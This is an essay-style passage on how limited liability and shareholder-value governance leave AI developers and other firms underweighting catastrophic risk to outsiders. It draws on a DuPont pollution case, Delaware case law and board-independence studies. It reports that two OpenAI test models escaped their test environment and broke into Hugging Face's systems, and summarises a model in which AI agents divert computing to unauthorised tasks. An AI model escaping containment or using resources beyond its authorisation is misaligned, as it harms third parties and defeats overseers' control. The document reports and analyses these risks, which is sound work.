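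With $10 trillion at stake, shareholders would lose from the release only if the chance of disaster were above 4% (20 / 500), while society would lose if it were above 0.2% (20 / 10,000). The same gap affects spending on safety. Cutting the chance of disaster by one percentage point is worth $5 billion to shareholders and $100 billion to society, so a measure that did this for $6 billion would be well worth the money for society but not for shareholders.

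A company is judgment-proof if it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which AI developers would be judgment-proof if they owed $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Based on their finances in mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay, while many of the start-ups plausibly could not. But $20 billion is small compared with the harm from a pandemic, and even those four companies were worth only a few trillion dollars each. Victims might also recover much less than a start-up had been worth, because its main assets are things such as algorithms, its brand and staff who can leave.

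### A test of the cap

Companies do seem to respond to the cap on shareholders' losses. Akey and Appel tested this on industrial pollution in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2020). American corporations own many of their plants through subsidiaries, and the parent company, as the shareholder, can generally lose only what its subsidiary is worth.

Under the Superfund law of 1980, the federal Environmental Protection Agency can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. The average cleanup costs $43 million, but some cost far more. The agency claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered only a fraction of its claims.

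Before 1998, whether a parent had to pay for an insolvent subsidiary's pollution depended on where the plant was. In some regions, federal appeals courts made the parent pay if it controlled the subsidiary or could have controlled it. Elsewhere, they did so only if the parent had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests, although a parent that ran the polluting plant itself could still be liable. The ruling gave parents in the first group of regions new protection and changed much less in the others.

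This allowed a difference-in-differences comparison like those researchers make with the 2003 listing rules. Akey and Appel used emissions reports from 1994 to 2003 for plants belonging to 6,953 parent companies. In the five years after the ruling, toxic emissions into the ground rose by 5% to 9% at plants whose parents had gained protection, relative to the other plants. These plants also became 15% to 17% less likely to change their production processes to reduce pollution, such as by modifying equipment. Akey and Appel found no change in output or employment, which suggests that the extra pollution came from less care rather than more production.

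The increase came mainly from subsidiaries with weaker finances, where the cap was most likely to matter. It was also concentrated in companies whose executives stood to gain from a more volatile share price. Boards may have contributed to the problem, because they set executives' pay.

Shares in the parent companies most exposed to the case gained about 1% around the time of the Supreme Court hearing. A researcher who judged the ruling by Tobin's q alone would have counted it as an improvement.

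The result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Other environmental laws still applied to working plants, which may have kept the increase small. The plants report their own emissions, though the agency audits them. Ground pollution is also gradual and fairly predictable, so we can't infer from a 5% to 9% increase how much extra risk of a sudden disaster an AI developer would accept.

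### Would the fear of ruin be enough?

A catastrophe would probably ruin the company that caused it, but in the worked example the threat of ruin isn't enough to deter its owners. Losing the whole company costs them $500 billion, so a 1% chance of losing it costs $5 billion, which is less than they gain from the release. They would fear the disaster exactly as much as a failed product that bankrupted the company and hurt nobody else.

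The objection is stronger where more than money is at stake. Limited liability protects owners' savings but not their lives, and executives who think an AI model might kill most people have a personal reason to hold back. Trout criticises the simple model of a judgment-proof firm for ignoring future profits and stakes other than money. Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. Trout suspects that other forces, such as the race for market share, matter at least as much as the cap on liability.

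A company's market value already includes the profits investors expect, so the $500 billion in the example accounts for that part of the criticism. The figure doesn't include the owners' fear for their own lives, but an owner who weighs only their own life against a large private gain still ignores everyone else who would die.

Many shareholders also own shares in hundreds of other companies. If an AI disaster wrecked the economy, they would lose far more than the value of the developer, so they should want the developer to take more care than the example implies. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) shows why this may not be enough. In the model, firms hand computing capacity to AI agents, which can divert some of it to tasks the owners never authorised. As the total diverted rises, so does the probability of a disaster that destroys part of every firm's output.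 Owners allow for the disaster when they decide how much to invest, but each treats its probability as fixed because no single firm can change it noticeably. As a result, they can all invest more than is good for society.

That result comes from the simplest version of the model. When Pinter adds a second industry, the market can invest too little in one of them. The model also assumes very many small firms, but only a few companies develop the most advanced AI, and each may be able to change the risk noticeably.

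Even unlimited liability would not help with the worst outcomes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that a penalty due only after an existential disaster is useless because "there will be no one alive to pay out". It proposes instead that developers put up money in advance and forfeit it if they release artificial general intelligence without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong.

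### The cost of smaller incidents

Developers may also have to care about safety because smaller incidents hurt their business long before any catastrophe. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests that releasing risky models could damage users' trust and the company's reputation, which might lead companies to spend more on safety than one would expect from short-term competition. Trout thinks market discipline works better for small accidents and for products that hurt the company's own customers, who can go elsewhere. It is weakest for catastrophic harm to people who were never customers.

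A recent case gives the argument some support. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not apply because the break-in fell far below its threshold. Most incidents that developers must report under the law involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI nevertheless responded by disclosing the break-in, starting to rewrite its safety rules and asking California to extend the law to models still in training.

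But how much this protects outsiders depends on whether the measures that prevent small incidents also prevent large ones. Suppose the developer in the example can spend $1 billion on a filter that stops embarrassing errors and prevents $3 billion in lost business. It can also spend $6 billion on the measure that cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth $5 billion to shareholders. It will buy only the filter, and its reputation for safety will probably improve. If the more expensive measure also prevented $2 billion of ordinary losses, it would be worth $7 billion and the developer would buy it.

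### How low is the probability?

Some people who work closely on AI do not consider a catastrophe unlikely. When the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) describes these figures as subjective beliefs and does not claim to have a model that produces precise estimates. He thinks AI may soon automate AI research, which could very quickly lead to systems far more capable than people. If developers build such systems without better ways of aligning them, he thinks humans will permanently lose control and most humans could die.

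Christiano's figures imply that the annual risk will rise from 4% in the first year to an average of about 6% in the second and third. A steady risk of 4% a year would come to only 11.5% over three years.

Other estimates are also high. Trout cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance of advanced AI causing human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm above 5% for all 24 and above 10% for five, even if companies and governments adopted cost-effective precautions.

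All of these figures are judgements, and Trout notes that AI experts are far from a consensus. But a catastrophe is not necessarily improbable just because researchers have no past cases to count.

If the probability of disaster were high enough, shareholders would join society in opposing the release in the example. At 15%, they would face an expected loss of $75 billion for a gain of $20 billion. Christiano's estimates, however, do not refer to one release by one company. If rivals are creating much of the danger, shareholders' interests depend on how much their own company's restraint would reduce the total risk. Suppose that total is 4%, and that a disaster would ruin the company whoever caused it. If holding back the model would cut the risk to 3%, shareholders would avoid an expected loss of $5 billion but give up $20 billion. They would be $15 billion better off if the company released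 the model, as they were when the total risk was 1%, while society would again be $80 billion worse off.

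## Does protecting shareholders also protect outsiders?

If a company had to pay for all the harm it did, its shareholders would bear the cost, so directors who protected shareholders would also protect everyone else. Studies of share prices, accounts and fines would then also be evidence about public safety. Many economists find this plausible. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) cites a 2022 survey of leading financial economists in which 30% said that maximising profit creates significant costs for outsiders and 47% said that it does not.

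### When a higher share price is good for everyone

John Armour of Oxford and Jeffrey Gordon of Columbia, both law professors, have set out what would have to be true. According to Armour and Gordon, in *Corporate Governance and Systemic Externalities* (2012), maximising the share price also maximises social welfare only if three conditions hold:

- The stock market is efficient, so the share price is the best available forecast of the company's cash flows.
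- Investors can diversify away the risks of the company's projects, because they own enough other shares for one failure to matter little.
- Private law and regulation charge the company for the costs it imposes on society.

An efficient market would not help much with catastrophes. Investors may well misjudge the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and they can't account for a danger that insiders hide. Even a perfect forecast of cash flows leaves out harm that the company will never pay for.

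Diversification protects shareholders from ordinary failures, such as a new drug that turns out to be useless, and American law encourages boards to take such risks. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not hold directors liable for an honest, informed decision that turns out badly. But a catastrophe would lower most share prices at once, so owning shares in more companies would offer little protection. Armour and Gordon point out in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (2014) that investors usually treat market-wide risk as something no single company causes, but they argue that large banks are an exception.

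For people who own no shares, the most important condition is that the company pays for the harm it does. Contracts, lawsuits or regulation might make it pay, but Armour and Gordon find gaps in all three.

Contracts protect only people who deal with the company. A bank's lenders can demand a higher interest rate if the bank takes more risk, but a business that might want a loan next year has no way to charge the bank for the risk that it will fail before then.

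Lawsuits mostly compensate for physical damage. If oil from a spill gets into a beachfront hotel's swimming pool, the hotel may be able to recover the profits it loses while it cleans up. A hotel several streets back usually can't recover the profits it loses when guests cancel because of the spill. Armour and Gordon mention that faulty software could also cause purely financial losses.

Regulation can fill some of the gaps, but a company can reduce what a rule costs it by making its activities safer, moving them into areas the rule does not cover, or lobbying to weaken the rule. Managers who care only about the share price will choose whichever is cheapest. Armour and Gordon cite a study by Coates, which found that companies in regulated industries spend more on political contributions than others do, and that among these companies larger contributions are associated with higher returns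 to shareholders. This is only a correlation, but if the lobbying works, a board that serves its shareholders more faithfully could leave outsiders with less protection.

The 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill is an example on the other side. American law capped some of the liability for such a spill at $75 million, yet by 2013 BP had recorded charges of $42.7 billion. It had even agreed to compensate people whose losses were purely financial. Armour and Gordon think BP did so because the government had hinted that the company might lose its licences to drill in American territory. A government angry with a rich company can make it pay far more than the courts would. Partly for this reason, Armour and Gordon are less sure that shareholder value is a bad guide for oil or nuclear companies than for large banks, which governments tend to rescue.

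However, BP had the money to pay. When the harm is catastrophic, even tougher courts and angrier governments can't make a company pay more than it is worth.

### Risks that investors would choose

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators tried to make large financial firms safer by aligning managers' interests with those of investors, for example by tying managers' pay to long-term results. In *Misalignment*, Schwarcz (2016) argues that this approach assumes investors would oppose excessive risks. Schwarcz calls a risk excessive for a person or group if its expected costs to them exceed its expected benefits. A risk can therefore be worthwhile for a firm's investors but excessive for the public.

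The AI developer's release in the earlier example is a venture of this kind, since it gains shareholders $15 billion on average and costs society $80 billion. Perfect agreement between managers and shareholders would not prevent it. A timid chief executive who put their own job first might be safer for the public than one who served shareholders well.

Banks may have had this problem before 2008. Armour and Gordon cite research finding greater risk-taking and larger losses at banks with more independent directors. Regulators may not have fixed it afterwards. Schwarcz notes that the Federal Reserve requires important financial firms to have risk committees, but directs those committees to consider risks to the firm, not to the public.

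Schwarcz proposes a public governance duty, which would legally require the people ultimately responsible for a firm, such as its directors, to consider systemic harm to the public as well as the interests of investors. He drafts a model statute with provisions on enforcement, defences, insurance and whistleblowing. The duty would apply only to financial firms whose failure could damage the whole economy. Almost every business decision affects outsiders in some way, and Schwarcz thinks requiring directors to weigh every such effect would be unworkable. However, the reasoning behind the duty seems to apply to any company that could cause a catastrophe.

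Armour and Gordon would instead make directors and officers of such firms personally liable to the firm for negligent oversight of risk, and shareholders could sue on its behalf after a large loss. Armour and Gordon are "far surer" of the problem than of this solution. The proposal suits banks, because the risks that threaten the public also threaten the bank. It would do much less to prevent harm that makes the company money.

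### DuPont's choice in 1984

Shapira and Zingales document a case where harming the public may have been the best choice for shareholders. For six decades, the chemical company DuPont used a substance called PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of it into the surrounding area. Shapira and Zingales used thousands of internal documents made public through lawsuits to reconstruct what the company knew and what its options would have cost.

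By the end of the 1970s, DuPont knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down in the environment and accumulated in the body. In 1981 it learned of a study in which rats exposed to PFOA gave birth to young with eye and nostril defects. It then monitored the babies of seven women who worked with the chemical, and two of the babies had similar defects. DuPont moved its female workers out of the unit but did not tell the authorities or the plant's neighbours. In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water from the area, which tested positive for PFOA.

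That May, the heads of nine business units met to decide whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it but install equipment to reduce the emissions, or change nothing. DuPont's medical and legal departments wanted to stop. But managers estimated that replacing PFOA would put $100 million to $200 million of profit a year at risk. The company kept using it without installing the equipment, and later more than doubled its production.

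Reducing the emissions would have been cheap. According to a memo from the meeting, an incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales convert this to a single sum of $18.8 million in 1984 dollars.

Shapira and Zingales estimate that the pollution did at least $369 million of damage to people's health, also in 1984 money. The estimate covers only the 70,000 people in the six nearest water districts, and only six diseases that an independent scientific panel later linked to PFOA. For each disease, they took the lowest available figure for extra cases, such as 21 cases of kidney cancer a year. They added up the cost of treatment and $3.6 million for each life lost, but left out damage to the environment and the suffering caused by illness.

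The health costs were therefore almost 20 times the cost of the incinerator, so it would have been worth building even if it had prevented only 6% of them.

DuPont's shareholders faced a different calculation, because what mattered to them was how much the company would have to pay, and when. These were the main payments up to 2017, with their value in 1984 at the article's interest rate of 9.8% a year:

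| Year | Payment | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Settlement with local residents | $107 million | $15 million |
| 2005 | Health study and medical monitoring | about $350 million | $49 million |
| 2005 | Settlement with the Environmental Protection Agency | $16.5 million | $2 million |
| 2017 | Settlement of about 3,500 lawsuits | $670 million | $31 million |
| | Total | $1.14 billion | $97 million |

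Each figure in the last column is the amount that would have grown into the payment if DuPont had invested it in 1984. For the 2017 settlement:

670 / 1.098³³ = 670 / 21.9 = 31

Shapira and Zingales round the total to $100 million. Suppose DuPont's executives had foreseen all of these payments but were unsure whether anyone would ever catch the company. By not building the incinerator they saved $18.8 million for certain, and they risked $100 million with probability p. In millions of dollars, the expected gain to shareholders was:

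18.8 − p × 100

Polluting was worth more to shareholders than building the incinerator whenever p, the chance of being caught, was below 18.8 / 100, or about 19%. If the executives thought it was 10%, polluting was worth $8.8 million more. The calculation assumes that the incinerator would have spared DuPont the whole bill and that the scandal would do no other damage to its business.

### How firm is the 19%?

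The article's figures are not all consistent. It describes the $100 million as the 1984 value of a $1 billion sanction in 2017. Discounted at 9.8% a year, a single $1 billion payment in 2017 would have been worth only $46 million in 1984. The $100 million is right for the payments DuPont made, because it owed a large part of them in 2005.

The incinerator's cost is discounted at 5.6%, the 9.8% interest rate minus expected inflation of 4.2%, which is reasonable for running costs that rise with prices. But $18.8 million is the cost of running the incinerator for ever, since 1 + 1 / 0.056 is just under 18.9. DuPont stopped using PFOA in 2013, and running the incinerator until then would have cost about $15 million.

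There is also some doubt about the interest rate itself. The 9.8% is the rate on three-month government debt, while an appendix gives a ten-year rate of 13.5% on the day of the meeting. The longer-term rate is arguably the better one for bills that might arrive decades later. (The article also adds 9.8% and 8% and gets 17.1%, but it uses that rate only to value the profits from Teflon, so the slip does not affect the 19%.)

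Here is how much each of these choices matters:

| Assumption | Cost of incinerator | Value of sanctions in 1984 | Pollution pays if chance of being caught is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | $18.8 million | $100 million | 19% |
| Incinerator runs only until 2013 | $15 million | $100 million | 15% |
| Interest rate of 13.5% | $11.8 million | $43 million | 27% |
| One payment of $1 billion in 2017 | $18.8 million | $46 million | 41% |

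The 19% threshold is clearly only approximate, but two of the three changes make pollution look more attractive to shareholders. The conclusion depends more on how likely DuPont was to get caught.

Shapira and Zingales think the chance must have seemed lower than 19%. Chemical companies were hiding a great deal at the time. When the Environmental Protection Agency offered a partial amnesty in 1991, they submitted 11,000 reports about risks, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. Shapira and Zingales also list four lucky events that helped DuPont's opponents. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the case. DuPont's staff had written candid emails without realising that a court could obtain them. West Virginia had just begun to let people sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they became ill. The lawyers used settlement money to pay for a health study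 of 65,000 people. If each event had a 50% chance, all four would happen only about 6% of the time.

The 6% is an illustration, not a good estimate, because DuPont needed to escape detection by every route and these four events made up only one. 3M, which supplied the chemical, had already announced that it would phase out PFOA after one of its employees raised concerns with the regulator. A different lawyer might have followed that up, though perhaps for a smaller settlement. Still, executives in 1984 may well have thought they would probably get away with it.

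Delay mattered as much as secrecy. If DuPont had expected to make every payment ten years sooner, the cost of the sanctions, valued in 1984, would have been $255 million, and polluting would have been profitable only if the chance of being caught was below 7.4%.

DuPont could afford to compensate its victims, but it paid late and might never have had to pay at all. A company that caused a sudden catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a huge cyberattack, would be unable to pay for most of the harm. People would notice that harm at once, although they might struggle to prove where it came from. Shareholders escape much of the cost in both cases.

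### Would independent directors have chosen differently?

The DuPont case is evidence about what was good for shareholders, but it does not test whether independent directors would have chosen differently. The documents show no sign that the board took part in the 1984 decision. The lawyer who fought DuPont questioned one of its chief executives under oath and came away thinking that the executive had not known the worst about PFOA at the time.

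The board was also not independent in the modern sense. Many of the non-executive directors were former executives, and others represented large shareholders. Every director except those on the pay committee was in a bonus plan tied to the company's earnings.

A more independent board might have asked more questions and found out about the drinking water. Shapira and Zingales want courts to press directors harder to monitor such risks, so that they cannot benefit from staying ignorant. What they learned would surely have horrified some directors. But directors who considered only the shareholders' money would have faced the same choice between paying $18.8 million now and possibly paying $100 million later.

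Directors' fear for their own reputations would not have changed the answer much. By the time the press began covering PFOA seriously in 2003, 19 of the 29 people on the 1984 board had died or retired. News coverage did not connect the other ten with the scandal.

It is also unclear whether the executives reasoned in this way. The memo from the meeting records a consensus that long-term exposure to low levels of PFOA was not a health hazard, although it left out important evidence. Shapira and Zingales accept that the documents do not clearly show a conscious decision to harm anyone. They chose DuPont because it was a respected company that seemed unlikely to behave badly. That makes the case a good counterexample to the idea that what is best for shareholders is best for the public, but it can't show how often the two conflict.

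### Investors who own the whole market

A good counterargument is that most large investors own shares in many companies, so a disaster would cost them money through their other holdings even if the company responsible never paid for the damage.

Armour and Gordon illustrate this with a bank whose shares are worth $1 million. A manager owns half of them and diversified investors own the other half, along with $100 million of shares in other companies. The bank can adopt a strategy with a 90% chance of gaining $333,000 and a 10% chance of destroying the bank. If the bank fails, all other shares fall by 10%. The expected results are:

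Bank's shareholders as a group: 0.9 × $333,000 − 0.1 × $1,000,000 = about +$200,000

Manager: half of $200,000 = +$100,000

Diversified investors: $100,000 − 0.1 × 10% × $100 million = −$900,000

The manager wants to go ahead, but the diversified investors, who own just as much of the bank, want to stop. This reverses the usual problem in corporate governance, where managers are too cautious for diversified investors.

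But the bank's share price would still rise. Diversified investors would expect to lose the full $1 million if they owned no shares in the bank, so holding the shares would leave them $100,000 better off. They would therefore be willing to pay more for the shares, even though they oppose the bank's strategy. A board study that judged the decision by share price would count it as a success, even if it left every outside shareholder worse off.

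Diversified investors also share only part of the public's interest. If the AI developer releases its model, outsiders bear an uncompensated expected loss of $95 billion. Consider investors who own all of the developer and every other listed company. If 50% of the outsiders' loss fell on those other companies, the investors would lose $32.5 billion on average (15 − 0.5 × 95) and would oppose the release. If 10% did, they would gain $5.5 billion on average and support it. The investors would break even if the share were about 16%.

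How far protecting shareholders also protects outsiders therefore depends heavily on the kind of disaster. A cyberattack that closed banks and factories would do much of its damage to listed companies. So would a pandemic, but the deaths would affect investors' portfolios only through the loss of workers and customers. The DuPont pollution was a disaster for people near the plant but probably made no visible difference to the stock market, so investors who owned the whole market had no financial reason to stop it.

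Even where diversified investors would lose heavily, they may not act. Most of them invest through fund managers, who compete to outperform one another. A manager who spends money persuading a company to be safer bears the whole cost, while rival funds that own the same shares get the same benefit. A disaster would also hurt the rivals, so the manager's ranking may not suffer. The investors who do put pressure on boards often hold a large stake in one company and want its share price to rise. Armour and Gordon thought funds might do better by lobbying together for stricter bank regulation, but they found little sign of such lobbying after the financial crisis.

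A shareholder vote would not necessarily solve the problem either. Shapira and Zingales think a vote on DuPont's 1984 decision would probably have made no difference, because one large shareholder had so much to lose from reducing the pollution and executives would have been unlikely to tell the other shareholders what they knew.

### What directors owe to diversified investors

In 2022 James McRitchie, a shareholder in Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued the company's directors and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in Delaware, where Meta is incorporated. He argued that most of Meta's shareholders were diversified, and that its directors therefore had a duty to consider how the company affected the whole economy. He alleged that they had pursued profit at the expense of teenagers' mental health, political debate and public safety. He pointed out that Meta put its spending on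 safety at $5 billion but had spent $44 billion in 2021 buying back its own shares.

McRitchie also argued that the directors' large holdings of Meta stock created a conflict of interest, by giving them a reason to let the company harm everyone else. Meta required outside directors to hold at least $750,000 of its stock. Studies such as Tan's, however, treat a stake like this as a strength because it gives directors a reason to prevent a crash.

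The judge in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024) dismissed the case, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company, not as owners of a portfolio. He considered this principle so basic that no earlier Delaware decision had needed to state it. He also acknowledged the problem McRitchie described, observing that a factory can profit from pollution if no law makes it pay for the damage. He did not decide whether Meta had caused the alleged harm, because at that stage he had to assume that McRitchie's factual claims were true.

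Meta also shows how diversified investors might be outvoted even if they all agreed. Institutions owned 75% of its publicly traded shares in 2023. Zuckerberg owned only 13.6% of the company, but his special shares carry ten votes each, which gave him a majority of the votes.

Under the ruling, directors do not have to protect their shareholders' other investments, but they may still be free to consider them. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) argues that the business judgment rule protects a board that decides to avoid harming outsiders, as long as shareholders tolerate it. This is a commentator's reading, not part of the court's decision. The commentary adds that boards already take account of diversified investors in other ways, such as sticking to one line of business and paying out spare cash. Those choices tend to make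 each company riskier, which suits investors who hold many others, so boards may be used to listening to diversified investors mainly when those investors want more risk.

Delaware law does set one firm limit on directors, who may not knowingly break the law to increase profits. This limit protects outsiders only as well as the laws that directors must obey. When DuPont made its decision, the Environmental Protection Agency could restrict a chemical in use before 1976 only if it had evidence of a substantial risk, and DuPont and 3M held most of the evidence about PFOA in their files.

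Laster noted that companies can go further by writing a duty to diversified shareholders into their certificate of incorporation, the document that founds the company. Directors would then have to consider harm to those shareholders' other investments, but they would still owe nothing extra to people who own no shares.

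## Board studies that measure harm to people other than shareholders

A few board studies measure injuries, violations or pollution instead of share prices. They are the best evidence on whether independent directors protect anyone besides shareholders, but their results conflict.

### Injuries at work

Lixiong Guo of the University of Mississippi and Zhiyan Wang of Wingate University used the 2003 listing rules to test whether independent boards make workplaces safer. They summarize the results in *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The data cover 377 companies from 1996 to 2008, according to Safety+Health's *Independence on corporate boards benefits worker safety, researchers say*. The rules required 88 of them, with nearly 1,600 workplaces, to change their boards. The rest, with more than 4,100 workplaces, already had independent boards.

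After the rules, the injury and illness rate at the affected companies fell by about 9% of the sample average, relative to the other companies. The chance that a workplace violated federal safety standards fell by 17% of its average. If that average were 20% a year, for example, the fall would be 3.4 percentage points.

The affected companies also spent more on safety, relative to both their assets and their sales, and became more likely to tie the chief executive's pay to safety. A board can make both changes, so it is more plausible that the directors caused the improvement. Moving to a fully independent audit committee also had a large effect on safety. This is a little odd, since audit committees deal mainly with accounts, and some of the benefit may have come from the rest of the 2003 package.

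Guo and Wang explain the result in terms of the shareholder optimum. Here is an invented company at which each injury costs $50,000, of which the company bears $30,000 and the worker and the public bear the rest:

| Safety spending | Injuries it prevents | Saving to the company | Saving to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | 60 | $1.8 million | $3 million |
| Second $1 million | 40 | $1.2 million | $2 million |
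| Third $1 million | 25 | $0.75 million | $1.25 million |
| Fourth $1 million | 15 | $0.45 million | $0.75 million |

The best amount for shareholders is $2 million, because the third million saves the company only $750,000. The best amount for society is $3 million. Directors who serve the shareholders will raise spending to $2 million if a careless manager has been spending $1 million, which will prevent 40 injuries. But they will also cut it to $2 million if a manager has been spending $4 million, and there will be 40 more injuries. On this explanation, injuries fell after 2003 because most of the managers had been spending less than was best even for shareholders.

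The improvement was greater at companies with a higher risk of labour lawsuits and more media coverage, which Guo and Wang attribute to independent directors' concern for their reputations. It was concentrated at companies with above-median ownership by long-term, employee-friendly institutions. It was smaller where unions were strong or companies competed harder for customers. Guo and Wang think both pressures had already limited how far managers could neglect safety.

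One reason for caution is that the two groups of companies started in different places. In 2000 and 2001, the companies that later had to change their boards had nearly 4.4 more injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time employees each year than the others. Suppose the others had a rate of 10, and that injuries then fell by 20% everywhere for reasons unrelated to boards:

| | Before | After | Change |
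|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that already complied | 10.0 | 8.0 | −2.0 |
| Companies that had to change | 14.4 | 11.5 | −2.9 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −0.9 |

With an average rate of about 10, that is a 9% fall even though the rule had no effect. Comparing percentage changes would avoid this problem. The higher spending on safety and the link with particular kinds of investor are harder to explain this way, so if those findings are right, the boards probably had some effect.

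Another study of the same period found the opposite. *Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety*, presented at an accounting conference in January 2022, also treats the American reforms as an outside shock to boards. Injuries rose at firms that moved to independent boards, and those firms became less likely to tie executives' pay to safety. The two studies' findings therefore conflict on how the boards changed pay as well as on what happened to workers.

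The conference paper suggests that outside directors might make work more dangerous because they may care too much about current earnings. Other research makes this plausible. Caskey and Ozel (2017) found that injuries were 10% to 15% higher when managers were under pressure to meet earnings expectations. The link was weaker in states where injuries raised a company's workers' compensation costs more. If independent directors add to this pressure, they could cause injuries that a less demanding board would not.

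Guo and Wang's account has more supporting detail, but the two studies seriously contradict each other, and it is unclear which is right. An Australian government report, SafeWork NSW's *Strengthening the priority of WHS for business leaders*, found that large listed companies with more independent directors had better safety outcomes, but this is only a correlation.

### Ratings of social responsibility

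Many companies spend more on the environment, their employees or local communities than the law requires. This is called corporate social responsibility, and several firms sell ratings of it. Studies that use these ratings cover many kinds of harm besides workplace injuries.

In *How do independent directors view corporate social responsibility (CSR)?*, Chintrakarn, Jiraporn and colleagues (2020) compared companies that had to add independent directors under the 2003 listing rules with companies that did not. Those that had to add directors cut their social-responsibility activities significantly relative to the others. The researchers think managers had been overspending on these activities to protect themselves, because a good reputation makes a company less likely to get into trouble. In their data, social responsibility reduced companies' risk.

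Pornsit Jiraporn, one of the five researchers, also co-wrote the study that found share prices became less volatile under the same rules. If both results are right, independent directors reduced risk overall even though they cut back on something that limited it.

*Corporate Governance Reforms Around the World* reached the opposite conclusion about social responsibility. It covers 3,514 companies in 34 countries from 2002 to 2011, or 20,293 firm-years. Fifteen of the countries reformed their governance rules during those years, and the study compares them with the other 19, which had reformed earlier. It measures environmental and social performance on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average score is about 0.5. After the reforms, the score rose by 0.021, or roughly 4% of the average. Hinks (2021), in *Good governance boosts companies' CSR performance*, quotes a line from the study that the reforms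 "appear to have a positive spillover for non-financial stakeholders".

Scores rose in eight of the ten categories, including emissions, health and safety, and product responsibility. They did not rise significantly for human rights or product innovation. The researchers also checked whether companies had only become better at publicising their good work, but found no change in how companies reported on social responsibility.

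The result had the same direction in all of the study's main tests, but its size varied widely. The estimate was 0.016 without American companies, 0.041 when the researchers compared only the year before each reform with the year after, and 0.087 when they weighted the data by the number of observations from each country. Some reforms promoted independent directors, while others concerned auditors or split the jobs of chairman and chief executive. Scores rose after all three types, so the other changes may have contributed as much to the gain as independent directors did.

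The study has the same weakness as the 41-country study of firm value that Baker and colleagues rechecked, because its comparison countries had already reformed. That can hide part of a gain, but it could also exaggerate this one, because the comparison countries started higher (0.654 against 0.487 among companies with data from both before and after reform) and may have had less room to improve.

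### Why the ratings and injury studies disagree

The choice of measure could reconcile Guo and Wang with Chintrakarn and colleagues, but it can't fully explain why the studies disagree. Ratings and injury counts measure different things. If a board cancelled a charity programme and bought better machine guards, the company's rating might fall while its workers became safer. But the conference paper counted injuries and found an increase, while the worldwide study used ratings and found an improvement, including in health and safety.

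The comparison group probably matters more. Chintrakarn and colleagues compared American companies that had to change their boards with American companies that did not. The worldwide study counted every American company as affected by the 2003 reform, including those that already had independent boards, and compared them all with companies abroad. Suppose scores changed like this:

| Group | Change in average score |
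|---|---|
| American companies that had to change their boards | +0.08 |
| American companies that already complied | +0.12 |
| Companies in countries that reformed earlier | +0.07 |

In this invented case, comparing companies within the United States gives an effect of −0.04. If the American groups have equal numbers of companies, their average rise is 0.10, and an international comparison gives an effect of +0.03. Both calculations are correct, but only the domestic one separates companies that had to add independent directors from those that did not.

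American companies supplied 52% of the observations from reforming countries, so this could explain much of the disagreement. The scores begin in 2002 and the American reform took effect in 2003, so there is only one earlier year of data, too little to check whether American scores were already rising faster than scores elsewhere. Still, the improvement remained when the researchers left out American companies, so independent directors may have had different effects in different countries.

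Ownership may explain some of these differences. Guo and Wang found the safety gains mainly where investors valued employees' welfare. In the worldwide study, scores rose more at companies with more institutional investors. They rose 0.02 less where the chief executive owned an unusually large share of the company, a difference about as large as the average gain. If independent directors do what shareholders want, they will raise safety spending at some companies and cut it at others, so the average effect will depend on which companies are in the sample.

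The period studied could also matter. *Corporate Governance Reforms Around the World* follows companies until 2011, and scores rose over those years in countries of both kinds. Investors who came to care more about social responsibility would have elected directors who also cared more about it. But timing does little to explain why the two injury studies conflict, since both examine what happened when the American reforms changed boards.

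Perhaps managers overspend on things that make them look generous and underspend on things nobody notices, such as maintenance. Directors who corrected both mistakes would lower ratings and reduce injuries. But this explanation, like the similar one for changes in share-price risk, can fit almost any result. More usefully, it predicts that the effect depends on who owns the company, and both studies that examined ownership found that it did.

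### Violations and toxic releases

Pollution comes closer than workplace injuries to a purely external harm, but the evidence on independent directors is weaker. In an early study, *Corporate Governance and Corporate Illegality*, McKendall, Sanchez and Sicilian (1999) looked at 150 of the largest American manufacturers. They found 2,076 environmental violations between 1985 and 1987, 919 of them serious enough to lead to an order or verdict, and compared these with the make-up of each board in 1983 and 1984.

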